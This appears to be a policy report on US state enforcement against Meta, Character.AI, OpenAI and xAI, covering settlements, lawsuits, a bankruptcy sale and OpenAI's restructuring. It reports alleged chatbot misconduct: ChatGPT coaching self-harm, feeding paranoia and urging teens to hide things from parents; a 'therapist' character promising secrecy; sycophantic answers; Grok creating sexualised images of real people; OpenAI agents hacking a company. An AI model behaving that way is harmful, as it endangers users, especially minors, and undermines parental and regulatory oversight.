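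The award is large for a state of 2.1 million people, at about $175 per resident. California will receive between $1.5 billion and $2.1 billion from the multistate settlement over ten years, or about $38 to $54 per resident. A small state can evidently do well by suing alone, but this verdict is under appeal, which makes the award less certain than a signed settlement. Penalties also do not by themselves change how an app works.

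### What Meta has to change

The settlement's design rules apply to users under 18. The main ones, as described in the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) and in Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), are:

- **Daily limit.** Teenagers get two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined, unless a parent lifts the limit.
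- **Night block.** The apps are closed to them from midnight to 6 a.m., again unless a parent agrees otherwise.
- **Notifications.** Meta silences most of them overnight and during school hours.
- **Feed and autoplay.** Teenagers can choose a feed that does not use Meta's recommendation algorithm, and can stop videos from playing automatically.
- **Appearance and popularity.** Meta must hide the number of likes and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
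- **Reports of harmful content.** Meta must answer 90% of teenagers' reports within six hours.
- **Age checks.** Meta must do more to find children under 13 and teenagers who have claimed to be adults.

An independent auditor will check compliance, report regularly and can take concerns to the attorneys general. The judgment also forbids Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features, so if another dispute arose over a feature like "Take a Break", the states could ask the court to hold Meta in contempt instead of filing a new lawsuit.

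Some of these rules are weaker than they sound. Messaging and long-form video do not count toward the two-hour daily limit, according to The Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas*, and the limit lasts only five years unless rival platforms adopt similar terms. Most of the other terms last ten years. Gonzalez Rogers worried about ways around the parental controls, the Daily Journal reported. All the limits depend on Meta knowing which users are teenagers. Meta argues that app stores should verify ages and pass the information to it, which would help but would also shift some of the work to Apple and Google.

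Other terms require Meta only to continue what it already did, such as the Teen Accounts it introduced in 2024, which have private profiles and content restrictions by default. Putting these measures in a judgment still has some value, because Meta can no longer drop them when they become inconvenient. The attorneys general had no judgment binding Meta in 2021, when it shelved Instagram for children after receiving their letter.

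### How many states, and how much money

News reports put the settlement at either $17.1 billion or $18 billion, and the number of attorneys general at 51 or 52. Texas probably accounts for both differences. The main group consists of 47 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands, according to the Georgia Attorney General's Office's *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (2026). These 51 attorneys general share up to $17.1 billion. Texas joined through a parallel judgment and gets more than $1 billion in addition, according to The Kerr County Lead. Meta's figures of 52 attorneys general and about $18 billion appear to include Texas. Florida and New Mexico are the only states that did not join.

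Neither total is guaranteed. By Meta's count, the states will receive about $12.7 billion in annual installments over ten years. They get the other $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok do two things:

1. They adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks.
2. They each pay an amount matching the $5.3 billion.

Half of the conditional money depends on YouTube's payment and half on TikTok's. If other platforms agree to similar terms, Meta's rules also tighten to a one-hour daily limit and a night block from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

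Meta expected to record a legal expense of about $10 billion for the agreement. Ten equal yearly payments totaling $12.7 billion would be worth about that much today at 5% interest, so the company may be planning to pay only the guaranteed part. Each payment would be about $1.3 billion, while Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion. The money is useful to the states, but Meta can easily afford it. The design rules matter more because they limit the time younger users spend on its apps.

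### How a settlement becomes a national standard

Meta has promised the new protections only in "participating US states and territories". But more than nine in ten Americans live in those places, so Meta may find it simpler to give everyone the same product.

The settlement grew that large because Meta had reason to want more states to join. Each state that signs gives up its own claims, so the company pays once and avoids dozens of trials. Only 29 states were plaintiffs in the federal case, but 48 took the deal, including some that had sued in their own courts. A state that joins late gets the same rules for its teenagers without paying for much of the litigation. Sagan warned about this kind of free-riding in backup systems, but here it helped by extending the rules to more people.

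Settling also let the states obtain rules they might have struggled to pass as laws. Trade groups have brought First Amendment challenges to many state laws on children's use of social media, and courts have blocked several. A company that agrees to a time limit gives up the chance to challenge it on those grounds.

Gonzalez Rogers also approved the deal quickly, within hours of the filing. The judgment took effect on August 27, starting the six-month period for product changes, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The Tunney Act's review did not apply to the states' deal with Meta. In the Live Nation case, by contrast, the DOJ signed its settlement in March 2026 and was still waiting for the judge's approval in late November.

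The conditional payment is an attempt to extend the standard to the rest of the industry. It gives the states a financial incentive of about $5 billion to pursue YouTube and TikTok, and Texas already had a trial against TikTok planned for the autumn. Meta argues that teenagers who reach the limit on one app will open another. Meta would gain if its rivals had to follow the same rules, but its argument is probably true. If YouTube and TikTok refuse to adopt the standard, the settlement may shift some teenagers' screen time to other apps without reducing it much.

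This settlement would be harder to repeat with an AI company. Meta settled with almost every state, but a deal with the smaller coalition now suing OpenAI would leave more states free to sue.

### What the settlement leaves out

The agreement settles only the governments' claims. Thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). Families cannot sue Meta for breaking the agreement, because it leaves enforcement to the participating governments and the courts, as JURIST notes. The agreement also does not promise families any of the money, which the states may spend on crisis lines, after-school programs, youth mental health services and similar purposes.

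Meta admitted no wrongdoing and the jury never reached a verdict, so no court decided in this case whether an app designed to hold a teenager's attention is an unfair product under state law. An attorney general who makes that argument against a chatbot company can cite the June ruling, which let the claims go to trial, but has no finding that Meta broke the law to rely on.

EPIC, a privacy group, credits advocates, families and attorneys general with forcing the settlement, but says more action is needed on the data practices behind the harm. The criticism has some merit, because Meta can keep collecting the data used for personalized recommendations even when a teenager chooses a feed without them. The settlement mostly limits when and how long teenagers use the apps, and does less to change how Meta profits from their attention.

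The attorneys general who signed the settlement present it as a historic win. Brian Schwalb of the District of Columbia praised the states' coordinated effort and said that Meta's own research had confirmed the harm, according to News From The States. Calvert is more detached, pointing out that a settlement gives neither side everything it wanted and that advocacy groups are rarely satisfied with one.

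### Florida refuses

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, rejected the deal on the day the others announced it. He called the sum "weak" and said Florida would not be bought off for "pennies on the dollar", according to Law360's *AG Says Florida Won't Take Part In Meta's 'Weak' $17B Deal*.

The figures partly support him. The guaranteed $12.1 billion for the main group is about 6% of what the four states at trial had asked for, and the full $17.1 billion is about 9%. But plaintiffs ask for the most the law allows, and they rarely get it. A jury could also have found for Meta, leaving the states with no money and no time limits.

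Florida also wants stricter rules. On October 7, Uthmeier asked a judge to bar children under 14 from Facebook and Instagram, limit older teenagers' screen time, and restrict advertising and direct messages, according to WFTV's *Florida AG seeks to ban users under 14 from Meta platforms* (2026). The age limit resembles one in a 2024 Florida law. He argues that the settlement proves Meta can verify ages and curb addictive features, as Law360's *Florida AG Seeks To Force Meta To Curb Addictive Features* reported. Although he turned the settlement down, it helps his case, because Meta will find it difficult to tell a Florida judge that such changes are impossible while making them in 48 other states.

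Florida is still taking a risk by holding out. If it had received as much per resident as California, its share would have been roughly $0.9 billion to $1.3 billion. Meanwhile, no judgment requires Meta to protect Florida's teenagers, though the company may choose to give them the same protections as teenagers elsewhere. If Florida wins stricter terms, Meta will have to follow two sets of rules, one of the coordination problems that separate trials create.

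### Five years of exposure

The states did very well on most of the tests for a backstop. They acted without federal help, obtained Meta's internal studies, questioned a senior executive under oath and won a binding judgment that covers most of the country. But they were so slow that everyone who was 13 when the investigation began will be an adult by the time the product changes are due.

Some of that time was useful. Meta introduced Teen Accounts while the lawsuits were pending, and the threat of a trial may have encouraged it to do so. The states also needed time to collect documents and defeat Meta's legal defenses, both of which strengthened their bargaining position. But an investigation of almost two years, followed by almost three more years before trial, is a poor way to protect people from a product they use every day.

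The delay would matter even more with AI. ChatGPT did not exist when the attorneys general began investigating Instagram, and by the time they settled, OpenAI was releasing models that could break into computer networks. Instagram changed much less over the same period, so rules based on evidence from 2021 still made sense for it in 2026.

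## Character.AI and ChatGPT: state action on chatbots that harm users

States were much quicker to take chatbot companies to court than they were with Meta. Attorneys general sent their first joint warning in August 2025, and Kentucky sued Character.AI less than five months later. By mid-October 2026, at least eleven states had gone to court against Character.AI or OpenAI. No state is yet publicly known to have won a binding limit on a chatbot through these suits, and Character.AI went bankrupt before the first suits ended.

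### Two warning letters

On August 25, 2025, 44 attorneys general, led by Tennessee's Jonathan Skrmetti, wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Anthropic and Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI. MLex's *More than 40 US state AGs demand companies end predatory AI interactions* (2025) reports that the attorneys general told the companies to protect children from sexual conversations with chatbots. News reports about Meta's AI assistants prompted the letters.

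In December a similar group wrote about "sycophantic and delusional" answers, which flatter users or feed their false beliefs. The group asked for independent audits and a procedure for reporting incidents.

Either letter can strengthen a later lawsuit, though neither obliged a company to do anything. In many states, the size of a penalty depends on whether the company knew, or should have known, that it was breaking the law. A company that received a warning from most of the country's attorneys general will find it hard to argue that it didn't know.

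### The first suits against Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, from cartoon heroes to therapists. Several states began investigating the company after a Florida mother sued it in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed a romantic attachment to one of its characters. The company settled that case and several others in January 2026.

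Kentucky sued Character.AI on January 8, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot. According to State AG Report, Kentucky alleges that the company exposed children to sexual content, violence, drug use and self-harm, lacked effective age checks and parental controls, and misled parents about the risks. The state also accuses the company of using people's chats after the fact to train its language model and hiding how it used children's data, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Kentucky is seeking an injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits from the conduct.

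Character.AI had already made its largest safety change when Kentucky sued. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that in 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots, a step the company described as more conservative than those of its peers. Kentucky still had reason to sue because the change did not address past violations and the company could reverse it at any time.

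Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine, which licenses doctors, instead filed a petition against Character.AI on May 1. Some of the company's characters present themselves as physicians, and a licensing board can object to that without proving that anyone relied on a misleading advertisement.

### Nine states sue OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026. Eight more states followed on October 14, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards for ChatGPT, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

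Seven of those eight attorneys general are Republicans, and the other, Arizona's Kris Mayes, is a Democrat. Partisan opposition to the White House therefore cannot explain most of these cases, although it may explain some other state suits.

Iowa's allegations are among the most serious. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the state accuses ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia, and coaching people to hurt others or kill themselves. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. OpenAI has not yet had to answer these allegations in court, and no judge has tested the evidence.

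The eight states have about 24 million residents, or roughly 7% of the US population. OpenAI could offer them a separate version of ChatGPT more easily than Meta could treat the 48 states in its settlement differently from the rest of the country, though OpenAI may not want the extra work.

### What Arizona has to prove

Mayes's main charge is in the title of the Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. Filips (2026), in *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*, describes the suit as combining claims of deceptive practices with claims about risks to minors. Arizona's UDAP law, the Consumer Fraud Act, bans deception, unfair practices and the concealment of important facts in selling or advertising a product. For the deception claim, the state has to show that:

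1. OpenAI said something about ChatGPT's safety while selling or advertising it, or left out an important fact and meant customers to rely on the omission.
2. The statement or omission was likely to mislead an ordinary customer.
3. OpenAI knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive. Arizona needs this only to collect civil penalties, which can reach $10,000 per violation.

Arizona does not have to prove that any particular parent believed the claim or that ChatGPT caused a particular teenager's injury. That helps the state, because the cause of a suicide or a psychotic episode is very hard to prove. It also makes OpenAI's internal records important. Arizona would have a strong case if the company's own tests showed that its safeguards often failed in long conversations while it told parents they worked, but a weak one if the tests supported the public claims, however disturbing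 some of the transcripts were.

The allegation that ChatGPT tells teenagers to keep secrets fits better under unfairness. To show that the injury outweighs the product's benefits, the state probably needs to know how often this happens. If ChatGPT discouraged a teenager from talking to a parent in one conversation out of 10,000, a million conversations would produce about 100 such cases. That is a lot of children but a small part of what the product does, and OpenAI would point to the other 999,900 conversations. Only OpenAI has the logs needed to measure the actual rate.

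The company may also argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers as speech. In May 2025 the federal judge in the Florida mother's case said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The case settled before an appeals court could consider the question. A false advertising claim avoids much of this difficulty because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims. An order restricting what ChatGPT may say to a teenager would be easier to challenge.

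### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI says it has already built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. According to Levy, it cites these measures and figures:

- ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, and users under 18 need a parent's or guardian's permission.
- The version for teenagers has safeguards meant to reduce exposure to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sexual or graphic content.
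- ChatGPT reminds people to take breaks during long sessions, and outside experts review the company's policies and the model's behavior.
- Nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to it for learning, information, skills or productivity.
- Teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average.

The usage figures suggest that most teenagers use ChatGPT in ordinary ways, but they provide little information about the users the states are worried about. If 98% of teenagers spent ten minutes a day on ChatGPT and the other 2% spent four hours, the average would still be under 15 minutes. The permission rule also offers weak protection if a child can avoid it by entering a false age.

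OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company wanted to work with states on policies that apply to the whole industry and "not just one company". Industry-wide rules have an advantage, since a teenager who finds ChatGPT too restrictive can open another chatbot. But the consumer cases are partly about what OpenAI told its own customers, and an industry-wide rule would not correct a false statement by one company.

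### Character.AI files for bankruptcy

Character Technologies, which was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under a judge's supervision while it deals with its debts. Character Technologies planned to sell most of its assets.

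Two days later, 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a 28-page notice. They acted "out of an abundance of caution" because the chats were sensitive, many users were minors and bankruptcy cases move quickly (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*). The company's first proposed calendar put the sale hearing six weeks after the filing. One lawyer at NAAG signed for 36 of the 40 offices, so small states could take part without finding their own bankruptcy specialist.

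The notice listed nine conditions for any buyer, including effective age checks, the removal of characters posing as therapists, doctors and lawyers, and a ban on using chats to train models beyond what users had agreed to. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) summarizes the conduct behind these demands, alleging that chatbots encouraged young users to take illegal drugs, commit crimes and hide content from their parents.

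Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company, but federal law makes an exception for governments enforcing consumer protection and safety laws. So Kentucky can still ask its court for an injunction and a penalty, but it cannot collect the penalty outside the bankruptcy. In a liquidation, penalties generally rank behind ordinary debts, so a large fine does little to deter a company that is about to liquidate.

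The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names Character.AI's two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, as defendants along with the company. This partly protects the state against the company's bankruptcy, which does not automatically shield the founders, so Kentucky may still be able to collect from them if it wins.

A bankrupt company can sell customers' personal information. But if its privacy policy promised not to transfer that information to outsiders, federal law requires the sale to fit the policy unless an independent privacy ombudsman reviews the sale and the judge approves it after considering whether it would break other laws. Much of the dispute is therefore about the wording of Character.AI's policy. The states point to the sentence "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." The company says the policy permits this transfer.

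The anoni.net community's *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the U.S. Trustee, a DOJ official who oversees bankruptcy cases, joined the states in asking for an ombudsman. Federal and state enforcers were aligned, as they were in their autumn investigations of OpenAI. On October 30 Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one.

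### Why a buyer could undo the limits on minors

Character.AI banned open-ended chat for minors as a company policy, without a court order or an enforceable agreement with a state. In a bankruptcy sale, the buyer takes the app, the brand and the models, usually free of most claims against the seller, and does not have to keep the seller's policies unless the contract or the judge requires it. The states told the court that the limits on minors were incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

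A buyer would still have to obey state law from its first day of ownership. Kentucky could sue it for letting chatbots have sexual conversations with children in the state, but would need a new investigation and a new complaint. If a consent decree bound the buyer, it could face contempt for the same conduct.

At first, the company included none of the states' nine conditions in its standard contract for bidders, filed on November 5, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. The contract also provided that investigations or objections by attorneys general would not count as a serious problem with the business, so a buyer could not use them to back out.

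Nine days later the company chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. The bidder offered $10 million in cash and would take over some liabilities. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the agreement's promises about users' privacy ended when the sale closed.

### Forty-two attorneys general object

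On November 23 a larger group of 42 attorneys general, now including Florida's, asked the court to reject these terms. The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to registered minors. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the buyer would receive profiles, IP addresses and the risk scores Character.AI had given to users it flagged, along with the chats. The buyer could ignore deletion requests and resell the data.

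According to the same statement, the company had also told bidders about safety failures and legal risks that it had not disclosed to the states or the court. A bidder formed in November might therefore have known more than states that had been investigating the company since the 2024 lawsuit.

*AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026) reports that the states also objected to a separate deal, in which Disney had offered $20 million for a permanent license to some of the company's technology. The license excludes the app and the chat histories, but the models may have learned from users' conversations.

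Jones (2026) argues on this ground, in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, that the court should pause the sale of both data and models until it knows how the company built them. Jones also cites a test by two consumer groups in which a "therapist" character promised to keep whatever the user shared between the two of them. A pause would protect users better, but at the company's rate of losses, three months would use up about as much money as the cash part of the winning bid for the app.

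Judge Shannon approved the opening bidder on November 24, on condition that it name its backer. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) identifies the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The company had asked to keep the name secret because disclosure might expose the investor's strategy, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026).

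### The December auction

Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the app, and Disney won its license. The terms for the app had changed a good deal since November:

| | November agreement | Result announced December 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $10 million | $24.7 million |
| Total value | Cash plus some liabilities | Over $32 million |
| Accounts of users under 18 | Included | Excluded, with their data |
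| Adults' chats | Included | Included |
| Bidder's backer | Secret | Octave |

Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) denies that the sale is to a data buyer. The company says user information moves with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, and that the buyer is committed to high safety and privacy standards. This reasonably defends moving adults' accounts, since many users presumably want to keep them. But it does not explain why the buyer should be free to resell the chats, which was one of the states' main objections. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the November deal put no limits on what the buyer could do with the data.

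The exclusion of minors' accounts is the clearest concession so far. It came nine days after the 42 attorneys general demanded it, and their objection probably helped. But children who gave a false age still count as adults in the company's records. A user who is now 19 may have told a chatbot about self-harm at 16, and the states had asked the court to protect chats created when users were minors, whatever their age today. The announcement also does not cover what will happen to the excluded data.

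Judge Shannon still has to approve the sale. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) gives the hearing dates as December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete both deals around December 31.

The bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe suggests how this may end. In 2025, states asked that the company get each customer's express consent before selling genetic data, which it called impractical with 13 million customers. The American Bankruptcy Institute reports that several states then agreed not to oppose a sale to a nonprofit run by 23andMe's founder, in return for safeguards that included a permanent right for customers to delete their data. The court approved the sale. The states did not get their consent rule, but the new owner has to respect the deletion right. A similar right for Character.AI's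 adult users would answer one of the states' main complaints without stopping the sale.

### Grok changes within three weeks

xAI made the fastest product change. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of real women and girls to make them appear nearly undressed. Grok posted the results publicly.

Foreign governments acted first. India ordered X to fix the problem on January 2, 2026. A week later, X restricted Grok's image tools on its network to paying subscribers, but critics were not satisfied. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following weekend, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on January 12.

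California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation on January 14. Within hours, X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Two days later, Bonta sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing nonconsensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material, and gave it five days to show what steps it had taken. On January 23, a group of 35 attorneys general asked the company to prevent new images and remove existing ones.

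The order of events suggests foreign regulators had more influence than the states. California may have affected the timing of the January 14 announcement, but xAI had surely been working on the change before Bonta spoke. Indonesia and Malaysia had cut off access to Grok, and Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The later state letters mainly pressed xAI to finish and keep a change it had already announced. That was useful because reporters kept finding ways around the new limits.

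The case over images on X was also unusually easy to investigate, because anyone could see the images and nobody needed a subpoena or an expert to recognize the harm. States are unlikely to fix problems with ChatGPT in three weeks, since a teenager's conversations with it are private and may become dangerous only after hundreds of messages.

### What the letters achieved

Most of the main safety changes came before any state had sued the company concerned. The exception is Character.AI's decision to leave minors' accounts out of its sale:

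| Change | When | State action by then | Binding when announced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT | September 2025 | One joint letter | No |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors | November 2025 | Investigations and one joint letter | No |
| xAI restricts Grok's editing of real people | January 2026 | Joint letters and a new California investigation | No |
| Character.AI leaves minors' accounts out of its sale | December 2026 | Suits, and a court objection by 42 attorneys general | Only if the judge approves the sale |

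OpenAI and Character.AI faced other pressures at least as strong as the August 2025 letter when they made the first two changes. A California couple sued OpenAI over their son's suicide the day after the letter's date, and the company announced its parental controls the following week. Character.AI faced several lawsuits from families, and the FTC had begun its chatbot inquiry in September. The letters probably added to the pressure by making state lawsuits look more likely. Bloomberg Government reports that some companies had begun changing their practices to prepare for possible investigations, but there is no good evidence that a letter changed a product on its own.

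Attorneys general could get more out of these voluntary changes by asking for a signed assurance as soon as a company announces a change. A company that has just told the public it will keep children out of open-ended chats could not easily refuse to put that in writing. If the states had obtained a signed promise from Character.AI in November 2025 that also bound any later owner, they would have had a much stronger argument for holding the buyer to it.

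## OpenAI's restructuring: charity law used to obtain safety commitments

In October 2025, California and Delaware obtained written safety commitments from OpenAI, of a kind that states never got from Character.AI, without suing and before any serious accident. OpenAI had started as a charity in 2015, and reorganizing as a more ordinary business was risky while the two states' attorneys general might sue to stop it. The commitments let a committee of the nonprofit halt the release of any OpenAI model. But after OpenAI's agents hacked another company in July 2026, California sued under laws other than charity law.

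### Why two states had a say

A charity has no owners. Its directors must use its money and property for the purpose in its founding documents. Members of the public usually cannot sue directors who fail to do this, so the attorney general does so on their behalf. OpenAI's stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries under Delaware law, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity".

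Delaware's authority comes from OpenAI's incorporation there. California's comes from a statute on charitable trusts. The statute also covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California, as the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) explains, and OpenAI does both.

An attorney general who thinks directors are misusing a charity's assets can investigate, ask a court to block a transaction, and seek the return of the assets or the removal of the directors. The assets can also go to a different charity. When nonprofit health care providers in California became for-profit companies in the 1990s, attorneys general made sure the public kept the value of the charitable assets. The California Wellness Foundation began with assets from one of these providers, HealthNet, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney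 General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*.

California's power over a Delaware corporation was open to dispute. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state of incorporation governs how directors run a corporation. Civic groups had petitioned Attorney General Rob Bonta to act, and in a May 2025 letter to him, OpenAI (2025) referred to the doctrine's "purported inapplicability" while insisting that it was complying with the law. The agreement that Bonta's office later signed left that question open. It applies Delaware law to the directors' duties but sends disputes to a court in San Francisco.

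### From the first plan to the agreement

Since 2019, OpenAI's nonprofit had managed a commercial subsidiary that capped investors' profits. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on October 9, 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to change this structure. OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, replied that any restructuring would ensure that the nonprofit "continues to exist and thrive" and receives full value for its stake, according to Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024). He did not promise that the nonprofit would keep control of the subsidiary.

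That December, OpenAI proposed that a new public benefit corporation run the business. Directors of such a company must balance a stated public benefit against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder and funded work in health care, education and science. Jennings disclosed her investigation in a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, as Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reported.

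In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would control the new company after all. Jennings's office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. The two attorneys general were probably the most important influence because both could sue, but Musk's lawsuit and a campaign by former employees and civic groups also added pressure. Jennings then looked for an investment bank to value OpenAI's assets (Bloomberg Law, *Delaware AG Seeking Bank to Advise on OpenAI Restructuring*, 2025) and hired Moelis & Company.

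The two offices also used the review to raise ChatGPT's safety for children and teenagers, an issue that had little to do with corporate structure. In September 2025, after meeting OpenAI's lawyers in Delaware, they wrote to the company about their "serious concerns", according to AP News' *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety* (2025). Unlike most of the 44 attorneys general who had signed a similar letter eleven days earlier, these two could delay a restructuring that OpenAI badly wanted. In return, they got only a vague promise that OpenAI would "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others".

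OpenAI and Bonta's office signed their agreement on October 27, and Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day. The California review had taken about a year and a half, according to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025).

### What OpenAI promised

Not For Private Gain, a group of legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee, counts 20 concessions in the two states' documents. The most important for safety are:

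| Commitment | Who can enforce it | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them | Both attorneys general; the nonprofit as a shareholder | Easily, because the rule is in the company's public charter |
| In safety and security decisions, directors consider only the mission | Both attorneys general; possibly shareholders | With difficulty, through board records and testimony |
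| The nonprofit's safety committee can require safeguards or halt a release | Both attorneys general; the nonprofit, under its contract with the company | Partly, because the states must hear of changes to the committee's powers but not of each decision |
| The states get 21 days' notice of a change of control, a new mission or weaker nonprofit rights | Both attorneys general | Usually, because charter amendments are public |
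| Executives meet the states' lawyers every quarter, and the company publishes a yearly report on its mission | Both attorneys general | Quickly, because a missed meeting or report is obvious |
| A second director serves only on the nonprofit's board within a year | Both attorneys general | Quickly, because board membership is public |

The nonprofit's control rests on a special class of shares, Class N. That control is incomplete because other shareholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The nonprofit may also give up its Class N shares. It would probably have to notify the states first, but they could not veto the plan. They would have three weeks to study it, with experts paid for by the nonprofit, and to go to court if they objected.

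The safety committee can stop a release even when a model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see the information given to directors. The committee's exact powers depend on a board document from September 2024 and a contract between the nonprofit and the company, and OpenAI has published neither. California's agreement entitles Bonta's office to a copy of the contract.

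The rule that directors consider only the mission is the most ambitious commitment and the hardest to police. Suppose a model scores just below OpenAI's risk threshold a week before a rival's launch. The directors would follow the rule if they approved the model because the tests convinced them, but break it if they approved it to beat the rival. The release would look the same to the public either way, so a state would need to know what the directors discussed to prove a breach.

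California's agreement sets no penalty for breaking a commitment, but a court could order OpenAI to comply. Bonta's promise not to object also depended on OpenAI having given his office accurate and complete information, so if it withheld an important fact, he could still challenge the restructuring. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, so OpenAI can't drop it on its own after a change of management or strategy.

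### The case for blocking the plan

Many critics wanted the states to reject the restructuring. The consumer group Public Citizen argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023, when its board fired Sam Altman as chief executive and took him back within days. A petition published by the San Francisco Foundation asked Bonta to move the charity's assets to independent nonprofits.

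Their main objection was that the same people would run both boards. Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board, so nearly every director responsible for supervising the company also helped to run it. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. The states' modest remedies were annual training on directors' duties and one more director outside the company's board.

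Critics also thought the nonprofit had been underpaid. It received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares if their value grows at least tenfold within 15 years, but it lost its right to all profits above the old caps. Not For Private Gain worries that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favor speed over caution. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) add in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that no independent appraiser confirmed that the exchange was fair. Delaware had its own financial adviser, but Delaware's announcement of the deal gave no valuation.

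Jennings told Delaware Public Media (2025) that she aimed to ensure that OpenAI's original mission continued and that the nonprofit had enough money to fulfill it. Her office presented the deal as a way for OpenAI to remain a leading innovator and one of the world's largest nonprofits. Bonta said the concessions he obtained would ensure that safety came first and that charitable assets served their intended purpose. Jennings also warned that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

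The restructuring reduced the nonprofit's power, as critics say. The nonprofit used to manage the whole business, and now it has special authority only over safety decisions and board appointments. However, blocking the plan would have left the same directors in charge of the old structure and probably led to years of litigation. The states greatly improved on the December 2024 proposal, which would have given them almost no say over the company's operations. They could have pushed harder for independent directors, since most of the other safeguards work only if people are willing to use them.

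### How OpenAI and the states have used the commitments

Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that Kolter testified in Musk's case in May 2026 that the safety committee had formally asked for model delays twice, and had caused other delays by requesting more data. He said nobody had resisted. This is good evidence that the committee can delay models in practice, but the public learned of the delays only because a private lawsuit went to trial, and does not know which models the committee delayed or why.

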